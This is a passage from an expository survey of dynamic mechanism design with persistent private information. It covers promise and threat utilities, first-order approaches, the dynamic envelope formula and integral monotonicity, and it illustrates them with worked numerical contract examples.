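*Promise keeping* means that an agent who was honest last period gets what the contract owes her:

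pA(H) + (1 − p)A(L) = V

*Threat keeping* means that an agent who lied last period gets exactly the payoff that was meant to deter her:

qA(H) + (1 − q)A(L) = Z

*Temporary incentive compatibility* means that neither type gains by lying now and telling the truth from next period on:

A(H) ≥ u(x(L), H) + δZ(L)

A(L) ≥ u(x(H), L) + δZ(H)

#### One step with numbers

This example uses the café contract that passed the single-misreport test earlier, but cuts the June bill for a large delivery from $60 to $50. July demand is high with probability 0.8 after a high June and 0.3 after a low June. July is the last month, and there is no discounting.

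After a June report of "high", an honest owner gains $50 in July if demand is high and $10 if it is low. After a June report of "low", she gains $35 or $10. The promised and threat utilities for July are therefore:

| June report | Promised utility | Threat utility |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = $42 | 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = $22 |
| Low | 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 10 = $17.50 | 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 10 = $30 |

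The two June constraints hold:

- An owner with high demand gets 100 − 50 + 42 = $92 from honesty and 50 − 20 + 30 = $60 from lying.
- An owner with low demand gets 30 − 20 + 17.50 = $27.50 from honesty and 40 − 50 + 22 = $12 from lying.

When designing the contract, the roaster instead works out July's terms from the two numbers carried over from June. After a June report of "high", it owes the owner $42 if the report was true and $22 if it was false. It therefore solves 0.8A(H) + 0.2A(L) = 42 and 0.3A(H) + 0.7A(L) = 22, which gives A(H) = 50 and A(L) = 10. A large delivery for $50 and a small one for $20 provide these gains.

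Suppose the roaster had written down only the $42. It could then replace the July deliveries with a $42 credit, whatever the owner reports. An owner who had been honest in June would still expect the promised $42, but an owner who had lied would now expect $42 too, so the threat utility would rise from $22 to $42. In June, an owner with low demand would then get 40 − 50 + 42 = $32 by claiming high demand, compared with $27.50 from honesty, so the July change would make the June lie profitable.

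If July demand did not depend on June demand, an honest owner and one who had lied would expect the same payoff from any July terms, so p and q would be equal and one number would be enough. Phelan and Fernandes (1999), in an earlier version of their paper, explain that when nothing private links the periods, the agent's valuation of each possible future contract is common knowledge. If private information does link them, her valuation depends on her true past type, which only she knows, so the designer has to record one payoff for each type she might have been.

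#### Solving for the whole contract

Some pairs of promises and threats are not feasible. For example, to give an honest owner $42 and a dishonest one $60, the July gains would have to be $34.80 if demand was high and $70.80 if it was low. An owner with high demand would then claim it was low, because every delivery is worth at least as much when demand is high. The designer therefore has to find the feasible pairs first, working back from the last period. If the contract has no last period, she can start with a set that is certainly too large and repeatedly remove the pairs that fail.

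The designer then finds the cheapest way to deliver each remaining pair. When the contract starts, the agent has not yet reported anything, so the designer has no earlier lie to deter and can choose whichever starting threat suits her best. Later she must honour the threats she has made, even if she could keep the same promise more cheaply without them. Phelan (1991), in *Recursive Optimal Mechanisms With History-Dependent, Privately-Observed Shocks*, points out that the best contract is therefore generally inefficient after the fact. For the same reason, the method only works if the designer can commit to the contract.

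Phelan also allows types to depend on several earlier periods. The designer then records one payoff for each way the agent could have deviated over those periods. In the holiday contract, second-month payoffs depend on the first type, so the firm has to treat the first type and the mood together as the customer's second-month type. The customer therefore reports both in the second month, as in Townsend's longer reports. The threat utility of a true H who claimed to be L is then at least 4, and the contract fails in the first month.

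### Many types

With more than two types, the designer needs one payoff for each type the agent might have had last period. Suppose she approximates each payoff by one of 20 values:

| Possible types | Payoffs to track | Combinations to consider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 400 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 million |
| 15 | 15 | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ |

Fukushima and Waki (2011), in *Computing Dynamic Optimal Mechanisms When Hidden Types Are Markov*, say the calculations are manageable with two types but soon become infeasible with more. They can shorten the list when past types affect the future in only a few ways. For example, suppose the café's demand has 15 possible levels, but last month's demand affects this month's only by changing the chance that the street will be busy. Demand follows one distribution in a busy month and another in a quiet one.

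The roaster now needs only two numbers, the owner's expected payoff in each kind of month. If these are $50 and $10, an owner who expects a busy month with probability 0.7 values the contract at 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = $38. Each of the 15 payoffs is a weighted average of the same two numbers. In general, the probability of moving from type θ₋ to type θ has to take this form:

π(θ|θ₋) = w₁(θ₋)p₁(θ) + … + w_K(θ₋)p_K(θ)

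Here each p is a probability distribution over current types, and the weights w are non-negative and sum to 1. The designer then needs K numbers, however many types there are. K is 1 when types are independent and 2 in the two-type café example.

The method reduces computation less when types are highly persistent. In Fukushima and Waki's numerical examples, a close approximation to a 15-type process with a correlation of 0.95 between successive periods needed at least four numbers. With 20 values for each number, there are 160,000 combinations instead of 3.3 × 10¹⁹, but Fukushima and Waki still consider four numbers too many for many computing environments. They suggest using longer periods, such as five years instead of one, to reduce the correlation. Their companion note, *Computing dynamic optimal mechanisms when hidden types are Markov and controlled by hidden actions* (2011), extends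 the method to agents who can secretly influence their own types, for example by investing in their skills.

### Hidden actions and bounds on a liar's payoff

*Dynamic Mechanism Design with Hidden Income and Hidden Actions* (Doepke and Townsend, 2003) studies an insurer that sees only its own payments. In each period, a customer privately learns her income and reports it. She then receives or makes a payment and privately decides how much to save or invest, which affects her chances of a high income next period.

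Under Fernandes and Phelan's method, the insurer would have to record one promise for each action the customer might have taken. Doepke and Townsend instead use one promise for each income she might have now, since her earlier action no longer matters once she knows her income. With 50 possible levels of saving and two possible incomes, the insurer tracks 2 numbers instead of 50.

The number of constraints is a bigger problem. A customer who lies about her income can also plan how to respond to each combination of payment and recommended action. Doepke and Townsend (2002) count these plans in a technical appendix to the paper. With A possible actions and T possible payments, there are A^(TA) plans for each false report. Three actions and four payments give 3¹² = 531,441 plans, and three actions and ten payments give about 2 × 10¹⁴.

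Doepke and Townsend shorten the list of constraints with an idea they credit to a 1997 paper by Edward Prescott. The insurer sets an upper bound on what a liar can get after each combination of payment and recommendation. It then checks that no action would give her more than the bound, and that the bounds add up to no more than an honest customer's payoff.

For example, suppose a liar will receive one of two messages with equal probability and can respond to either with one of three actions. The actions are worth 6, 8 and 3 after the first message and 5, 2 and 9 after the second. She has nine plans, and the best one takes the best action after each message, for an average of (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. So the insurer can find this value by setting bounds of 8 and 9. This takes seven inequalities, three for each bound and one for their average.

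The reduction is much larger with more messages. With three actions and four payments, there are 12 combinations of payment and recommendation, so the insurer needs 12 × 3 + 1 = 37 inequalities for each false report instead of 531,441, and with ten payments it needs 91.

Doepke and Townsend's other solution is to ask the customer for her income twice, before and after she receives the payment. The insurer makes honesty optimal the second time even if she lied the first time, much as Townsend did between periods. Because she already knows the payment when she reports again, she only has to plan a response to each recommendation. With three actions, that leaves 3³ = 27 plans to check for each payment and false report. This number still grows exponentially with the number of actions, whereas the number of bounds grows only with the square of the number of actions.

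With these methods, Doepke and Townsend can compute the best insurance when customers can save secretly. Insurance improves on private borrowing and saving if hidden savings earn a low return, or if they earn a high return that is uncertain and unobserved. But Krebs and Scheffel, who study hidden effort, note that tracking promises quickly becomes too demanding when people can invest in several ways or when shocks affect the whole economy.

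### Keeping only a value and a slope

If types lie in an interval, the designer would have to record a curve giving the contract's value to an agent of each possible past type. Kapicka (2013), in *Efficient Allocations in Dynamic Private Information Economies with Persistent Shocks*, avoids this with a *first-order approach*, which considers only very small lies. The designer then needs only the curve's height and slope at the reported type. The height is the promised utility, and the slope is the rate at which the contract's value changes with the agent's type.

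For example, suppose a café owner reports that she needed 10 sacks of beans in June. If the report is true, her contract is worth $40 to her from July on, and the slope of that value with respect to her true need is $2 per sack. An owner who needed 10.1 sacks but reported 10 would therefore get about $40.20 from the same contract.

The approach simplifies the incentive constraint and reduces the number of quantities the designer has to track. In the earlier paper *Optimal Taxation with Persistent Shocks*, Kapicka describes the second benefit as the new one. In the continuous-time insurance model of Williams's *Persistent Private Information*, the best contract depends on the customer's reported income and the same two quantities, her utility under the contract and her marginal utility.

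The drawback is that a designer who records only the height and slope at the reported type cannot distinguish between curves that match there but differ elsewhere. Let d be the number of sacks by which the owner's true June demand exceeds the 10 she reported. The contract might be worth 40 + 2d dollars to her, or 40 + 2d + 0.16d³. If d is 0.1, both come to about $40.20, but if d is 5, they come to $50 and $70. Suppose that June payoffs are the same for every report, and that an owner who needed 15 sacks would get $60 from July on by being honest. By reporting 10, she would lose $10 under the first contract but gain $10 under the second.

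She therefore has to solve the simplified problem, reconstruct the full contract and check it against larger lies. Kapicka finds conditions that guarantee the approach is valid and verifies it numerically in a model where people's productivity follows a random walk. But the check can fail because, according to *Optimal Dynamic Contracting*, constraints on larger lies generically bind when the contract is long enough and types are persistent enough. Fukushima and Waki recommend their own method as a fallback in such cases, because it accounts for every misreport from the start.

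## Solving with local conditions and testing the result

When types come from an interval, researchers usually do as Kapicka does and solve an easier problem with only the constraints against very small lies, then test the solution against large ones. Dropping constraints can only help the designer, so the easier problem gives an upper bound on her payoff. If the solution passes the test, it is the best contract. If it fails, the bound still holds, but she has to look for another contract.

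Kapicka works recursively, but Pavan and colleagues work with whole sequences of types and start from a formula for how an agent's payoff changes with her type.

### The envelope formula

With a single report, the formula follows from a short argument. If an agent's type rises slightly, she could adjust her report, but her old report was already optimal, so a small adjustment has almost no effect on her payoff. Her payoff therefore changes only because her type enters it directly. In the auction where the auctioneer halves the bids, a bidder with value v wins with probability v and expects to gain v²/2. If her value rises from 0.80 to 0.81, her expected gain rises by about 0.008, the increase in her value times her probability of winning.

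Over several periods, a higher type today also tends to mean higher types later. Pavan and colleagues isolate this effect by writing each later type as a function of earlier types and a random shock independent of them. The *impulse response* Iₜ is how much the type in period t rises per unit increase in the initial type, holding all the shocks fixed. In a first-order autoregression with coefficient φ, each type is φ times the previous one plus a shock, so Iₜ = φᵗ.

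Let V(θ₀) be the expected payoff of an honest agent with initial type θ₀, and let uₜ be her payoff in period t before payments. The *dynamic envelope formula* is:

V′(θ₀) = E[I₀ ∂u₀/∂θ₀ + δI₁ ∂u₁/∂θ₁ + δ²I₂ ∂u₂/∂θ₂ + …]

Each term multiplies the effect of the initial type on a later type by the effect of that later type on her payoff. (I₀ is 1.)

If an agent follows a fixed plan for reporting her later types, her payoff can jump as her initial type changes. In the earlier example, a buyer's value never changes, and she gets the good at a price of 0.5 if her two reports agree and are at least 0.5. The plan "report 0.6, then tell the truth" gains her 0.1 if her value is exactly 0.6 and nothing otherwise. In their proof, Pavan and colleagues therefore imagine that the agent reports her initial type and then her shocks. The shocks do not depend on her initial type, so her later reports stay the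 same when that type changes.

For other processes, the impulse response comes from holding the agent at the same percentile of the distribution of her next type. If F(θ₁|θ₀) is the distribution and f its density, then:

I₁ = −(∂F(θ₁|θ₀)/∂θ₀)/f(θ₁|θ₀)

David Baron and David Besanko, who used a two-period version of the impulse response in 1984, described it as a measure of how informative the first type is about the second. Pavan and colleagues prefer the term "impulse response" because the measure can stay the same when informativeness changes. If θ₁ equals θ₀ plus noise, the impulse response is 1 however large the noise is, but more noise makes θ₀ less informative about θ₁.

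Payments do not appear in the formula, so the allocation rule alone determines every initial type's expected payoff, up to a constant. The result is stronger with one agent, because if two payment rules make the same allocation rule incentive compatible, their present values differ by the same constant for almost every sequence of types.

### A sale to a buyer whose type changes

Suppose a buyer's initial type is uniform on [0, 1], and each later type is half the previous one plus a shock uniform on [0, 0.5]. If her type in period t is θₜ, a quantity x in that period is worth (1 + θₜ)x to her and costs the seller x²/2, so the efficient quantity is 1 + θₜ. This is a special case of an example from Pavan and colleagues.

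The seller keeps only the envelope formula for the initial type and the requirement that the lowest type is willing to take part. By the formula, an extra unit in period t for buyers of initial type θ₀ raises the slope of V at θ₀ by 0.5ᵗ, before discounting. Every buyer with a higher initial type then has to receive that much more. A fraction 1 − θ₀ of buyers have higher types, and the density at θ₀ is 1, so each unit costs the seller (1 − θ₀) × 0.5ᵗ in extra payoff to other buyers. He therefore sells:

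xₜ = 1 + θₜ − (1 − θ₀) × 0.5ᵗ

If the initial type is 0.4 and every shock takes its average value of 0.25, the quantities are:

| Period | Buyer's type | Efficient quantity | Distortion | Quantity sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 1.475 | 0.15 | 1.325 |

The distortion halves each period because the initial type matters half as much as it did the period before. Later shocks cause no distortion of their own. The buyer did not know them when she signed, so the seller can charge for their expected value in advance.

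The rule is monotone in every report. Raising the initial report by 0.1 raises the initial quantity by 0.2, the next by 0.05 and the one after by 0.025. Raising a later report by 0.1 raises that period's quantity by 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged.

The seller can also run this contract without asking for later types. *Optimal Dynamic Mechanism Design and the Virtual Pivot Mechanism* (Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh, 2011) describes a contract for a single buyer in which her first report fixes a price list for later periods. In this example, a buyer who reported 0.4 could buy any quantity at cost plus 0.30 per unit in period 1 and at cost plus 0.15 per unit in period 2. A buyer of type θ₁ would then choose x₁ = 1 + θ₁ − 0.30, as the rule requires. An initial payment that depends on her first report gives her a reason to make it honestly.

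### Other patterns of distortion

Distortions need not shrink steadily. Pavan and colleagues give a two-period example in which a buyer's second type always lies between 0 and 1, and a higher first type makes high second types more likely. If her first type is 0.5, the impulse response is 2θ₁(1 − θ₁), where θ₁ is her second type. The distortion is 0.25 when θ₁ is 0.5 and zero when θ₁ is 0 or 1, so the lowest and highest second types both receive the efficient quantity.

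If a higher first type sometimes leads to a lower second type, the impulse response is negative and the seller sells more than the efficient quantity. This can happen in Courty and Li's model when buyers differ in how uncertain they are about the value of a trip.

With only two types, distortions can vanish suddenly. In a 2005 model by Marco Battaglini, a customer's type is either low or high, and a high type is more likely to be high next period than a low one. Pavan and colleagues explain his results with a discrete version of the impulse response. Any shock that turns a low type high would also have kept a high type high. So once the type has changed, the earlier type no longer matters, and the customer receives the efficient quantity from then on. With many types, changes that remove the whole effect of the initial type become rare, and the results look more like those for a continuum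 of types.

### The exact test

The envelope formula says how fast an honest agent's payoff rises with her type. To test a large lie, the designer also needs to know how fast a dishonest agent's payoff rises. Let D(q; r) be the rate at which the payoff of an agent of type q increases with her type if she reports r now and is honest later. The *integral monotonicity* condition is:

∫ᵣ^θ [D(q; q) − D(q; r)] dq ≥ 0

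The condition must hold for every true type θ, every report r, every period and every honest history. Under the technical assumptions of Pavan and colleagues, in a Markov environment, some payment rule makes an allocation incentive compatible if and only if the allocation satisfies this condition.

The integral equals the agent's loss from reporting r when her true type is θ. If her true type were r, that report would be honest and she would lose nothing. As her true type moves from r to θ, her payoff from honesty changes at rate D(q; q) and her payoff from still reporting r changes at rate D(q; r). Integrating the difference between these rates from r to θ gives the loss. This calculation uses the earlier result that an agent in a Markov environment wants to return to the truth after a lie.

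For the sale above, with two periods and no discounting, D(q; r) = 2.25r + 0.25q + 0.375. The difference inside the integral is 2.25(q − r), so a buyer of type θ who reports r loses 1.125(θ − r)², which is positive for any lie about the initial type. A buyer of type 0.8 gets 1.10 by reporting truthfully and 0.92 by reporting 0.4, a loss of 0.18.

Calculating D for every possible lie is often difficult, so Pavan and colleagues list four easier conditions, each of which implies the ones below it. For a buyer who values each unit at her type, they amount to the following:

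| Condition | What a higher report must do | Extra assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong monotonicity | It never lowers the quantity in any period. | Past allocations do not affect types, and higher types make higher later types more likely. |
| Ex-post monotonicity | It never lowers the total quantity, with each period weighted by its discount factor and impulse response, for any sequence of types. | Past allocations do not affect types. |
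| Average monotonicity | It never lowers the expected value of that weighted total. | None |
| Single crossing | The expected total after an honest report is at least as high as after any lower report and no higher than after any higher one. | None |

Single crossing in turn implies integral monotonicity. The sale satisfies the strongest condition in the table. Suppose instead that each type is half the square of the previous one plus the shock. A change in the middle type then affects the last type more when the middle type is high. If the initial type is 0.5, the distortion in the last of three periods is 0.25θ₁, where θ₁ is the middle type. Raising the middle report from 0.2 to 0.6 increases the middle quantity by 0.4 but lowers the last one by 0.1. Strong monotonicity fails, but the weighted total still rises by at least 0.3 because the weight on the last quantity is at most 1. The rule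 is therefore ex-post monotone, so the seller can use it.

Auctions in which bidders learn a good's value by winning it need an even weaker condition, because past allocations affect bidders' types. Pavan and colleagues show that the best auction in this setting satisfies average monotonicity but not ex-post monotonicity.

### Outside Markov environments

Neither the envelope formula nor the upper bound on the seller's profit requires types to be Markov. Without the Markov assumption, however, the test becomes difficult, because the designer no longer knows how an agent would report after a lie. She can still look for payments that make the agent report truthfully even after lying. The contract is incentive compatible if she finds them, but it may also be incentive compatible without them, as it was for the buyer whose value is the product of her two types.

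Pavan and colleagues identify some cases where the test still works, including types whose history matters only through one number that is itself Markov. Kakade and colleagues handle another group by asking agents to repeat all their past information in every period, much as Townsend did. Their method covers *separable* environments, where the first signal is independent of the later ones and the agent's value takes one of two forms:

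- a function of the first signal multiplied by a function of the later signals and the seller's actions
- a function of the later signals and actions, plus a term in which the first signal multiplies a function of the actions alone

The later signals can depend on each other in any way.

For example, suppose a retailer knows her profit margin at the start and learns her demand over time, and a unit is worth her margin times her demand. The seller's best contract charges her an initial fee and then offers every unit at the same price. If margins are uniform on [0, 1] and a unit costs $10 to make, a retailer with a margin of 1 pays $10 per unit, one with a margin of 0.75 pays $15 and one with a margin of 0.6 pays $30. The seller does not serve retailers with margins of 0.5 or less. Retailers with higher margins pay a larger initial fee for their lower price. The price stays constant even if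 everyone expects demand to grow, because the margin affects the value of a unit in the same proportion in every period.

In these environments, agents are willing to correct an earlier lie, so the designer has to test only the first report. Kakade and colleagues use a condition they call *interval dominance*, which is similar to integral monotonicity applied to that report.

Tian extends integral monotonicity to agents who also take hidden actions, and allows types to depend on the whole history. Tian also cites Pavan's 2026 survey of contracting with learning, experimentation and changing types.

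### When persistent types break the shortcut

The solution to the easier problem can fail the test even in a simple Markov environment. Pavan and colleagues credit Battaglini and Rohit Lamba with pointing out that types that rarely change can cause this failure. In the two-period sale, suppose the buyer's second type equals her first with high probability and is otherwise a fresh draw from [0, 1]. The impulse response is 1 if her type stays the same and 0 if it changes. After a first report of 0.4, the seller wants to distort the second quantity only if the buyer reports exactly 0.4 again. She would get 0.8 units after a second report of 0.4 but 1.3 after a report of 0.3. No payments can make both types report honestly, because a buyer of type 0.4 values the extra half unit more than one of type 0.3 does.

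In a model with three types, the buyer can gain from a large lie even when she cannot gain from small ones. Suppose each unit is worth 4, 5 or 6 to the buyer, with initial probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and x units again cost x²/2. Between the two periods, her value stays the same with probability 0.8 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.1. The seller considers only lies in which the buyer claims the next value down.

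After a first report of 5, his solution is to sell 4 units if the second report is 4, 3.25 units if it is 5 and 6 units if it is 6. Only the middle quantity is distorted. Suppose he sets payments so that each type is just willing not to claim the next value down, and a buyer worth 4 gets zero in the second period. A buyer worth 5 then gets 4, and a buyer worth 6 gets 4 + 3.25 = 7.25. But if the buyer worth 6 claims a value of 4, she gets 4 units at a price of 16 and gains 24 − 16 = 8. She loses nothing by claiming 5 but gains 0.75 by skipping a step and claiming 4. (A buyer worth 4 also gains 0.75 by claiming 5, another lie that the seller ignored.)

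The quantities after a first report of 5 are in the wrong order only if the value stays the same with probability above 0.5. Below that, the distortion for a value of 5 is small enough that its quantity stays above 4.

*Optimal Dynamic Contracting* shows that this kind of failure is common. Battaglini and Lamba prove that, except for special type processes, the solution to the easier problem violates incentive compatibility if the parties interact frequently enough. When periods are short, types change little from one period to the next and future payoffs are large compared with current ones. Most of the examples researchers had solved satisfied a strong form of monotonicity, which may have made this approach look more reliable than it is.

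Battaglini and Lamba suggest restricting attention to contracts in which higher types never receive less. In the three-type example, the seller can give buyers worth 4 and 5 the same second-period quantity after a first report of 5. The best common quantity is 3.33, an average of 4 and 3.25 weighted by the probabilities of the two buyer values. The resulting contract is incentive compatible and gives the seller an expected profit about 0.006 below an upper bound of about 21.13. *Supplement to “Optimal dynamic contracting”* (Battaglini and Lamba, 2019) gives a separate numerical example in which monotone contracts are approximately optimal.

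### When the easier problem assumes too much

The easier problem is equivalent to one in which the seller can see everything the buyer learns after her first report. Kakade and colleagues give two examples in which the seller earns more under this assumption than he could without it.

In one example, the buyer's value is her second signal, and her first signal helps to predict it. Suppose half the buyers expect an average value of 40 and half expect 60. A seller who could see the value would charge that amount and earn 50 on average. A seller who cannot see it could earn 50 only by always selling and leaving the buyer no gain. But if he always sells, all buyers must expect to pay the same total, since otherwise they would choose the report with the lowest expected payment. Buyers who expect a value of 40 will not pay more than that, so he would earn at most 40 on average. To get a tighter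 upper bound on his revenue, one can write the second signal as a function of the first signal and an independent shock, and assume that the seller sees only the shock.

The other example shows that independence is not always enough. The first signal s is uniform on [0, 1], and the second is + or × with equal probability. The good is worth s + 2 after + and 10s after ×, using numbers that fit the original formulas. A seller who could see the second signal would always sell after +, but after × only if s were at least 0.5.

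No prices will implement this rule if the second signal is private, even though the buyer's value and her expected payoff both rise with s. Under the rule, a buyer with s = 0.4 gets the good when it is worth 2.4 to her but not when it is worth 4, and she can choose which second signal to report.

Kakade and colleagues use a buyer's lie that covers both periods to prove that the seller cannot reach the bound. Suppose a buyer with s = 0.5 first reports 0, then reports + when she sees × and × when she sees +. Her reports have the same probabilities as those of an honest buyer with s = 0, who expects to pay 1, so she also expects to pay 1. She gets the good when it is worth 5, which happens half the time, so she expects to gain 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. Under the seller's solution, she would expect to gain only 0.25 by reporting honestly.

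### The dispute over Williams's insurance contract

The test also depends on which lies the designer allows for. In Williams's 2011 model, an insurer covers a customer whose income changes continuously and is known only to her. Williams found that the best contract eventually drives her consumption up without limit. In earlier models, consumption instead falls without limit, a result called *immiseration*. Bloedel, Krishna and Strulovici (2023) raise three objections to Williams's analysis in *Persistent Private Information Revisited*.

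Their first objection is that Williams ruled out too many lies. He stated the common assumption that the customer cannot report more income than she has, but his proofs used a stronger one, that she cannot overstate any *change* in her income. Suppose she earns 10 in January and reports 8, and her income rises to 12 in February. The stated assumption would let her report 12, but the stronger one limits her reported rise to 2, so she could report at most 10. Once she had understated her income, she could never be truthful again. The proofs therefore left out every plan in which she lies for a while and then returns to the truth, including the single misreports on which most tests rely.

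The second objection concerns lies that grow forever. Understating income under this contract works like borrowing, because it raises the customer's consumption now and lowers what she is owed later. Williams's infinite-horizon model put no limit on how fast the understatements could grow. If they grow faster than the interest rate, she can keep covering old lies with new ones, as in a Ponzi scheme, and do better than by being honest. The contract is therefore not incentive compatible under Williams's assumptions when income tends to return to its average. Bloedel and colleagues add a limit on this growth, similar to the usual rule against rolling over debt forever, and prove that the contract is then incentive compatible even if the customer can overstate her income and correct past lies.

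Their third objection matters most economically. Even with the growth limit, Williams's contract is not the best one if income tends to return to its average. That contract gives the customer exactly what she would get by saving and borrowing on her own at the market interest rate. The insurer can do better by taxing the interest on her savings.

Suppose the market rate is 5% a year and a gap between income and its average closes at a rate of 20% a year. Without a tax, the customer's consumption rises by 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20 for each extra unit of income. A tax of one fifth of her interest lowers her rate of return to 4%, so her consumption rises by 0.04/(0.04 + 0.20) = 0.17 instead. The tax reduces her risk but also distorts when she consumes. If her risk aversion and the volatility of her income are both 1, providing the same lifetime utility without the tax costs the insurer 8.0 more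 than full insurance would, and the tax reduces this extra cost to about 6.0. Williams missed this improvement because he chose the contract's starting point from an incorrect numerical solution.

These three problems are independent, and none of them comes from using continuous time. Williams's first-order approach remains valid, and later researchers have used it widely. According to Bloedel and colleagues, his contract is also the best one in two special cases. In the first, income changes are permanent, and his contract is the best of all those that satisfy the first-order condition. In the second, the customer can secretly save and borrow at the market rate, which would let her avoid any tax.

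His conclusion about long-run consumption holds when income changes are permanent, but his analysis does not support it when they fade. Bloedel and colleagues expect immiseration in that case too, based on related results in discrete time. The best contract with a savings tax is still probably not optimal among all contracts, and nobody has yet fully characterised the optimal contract for income that returns to its average.
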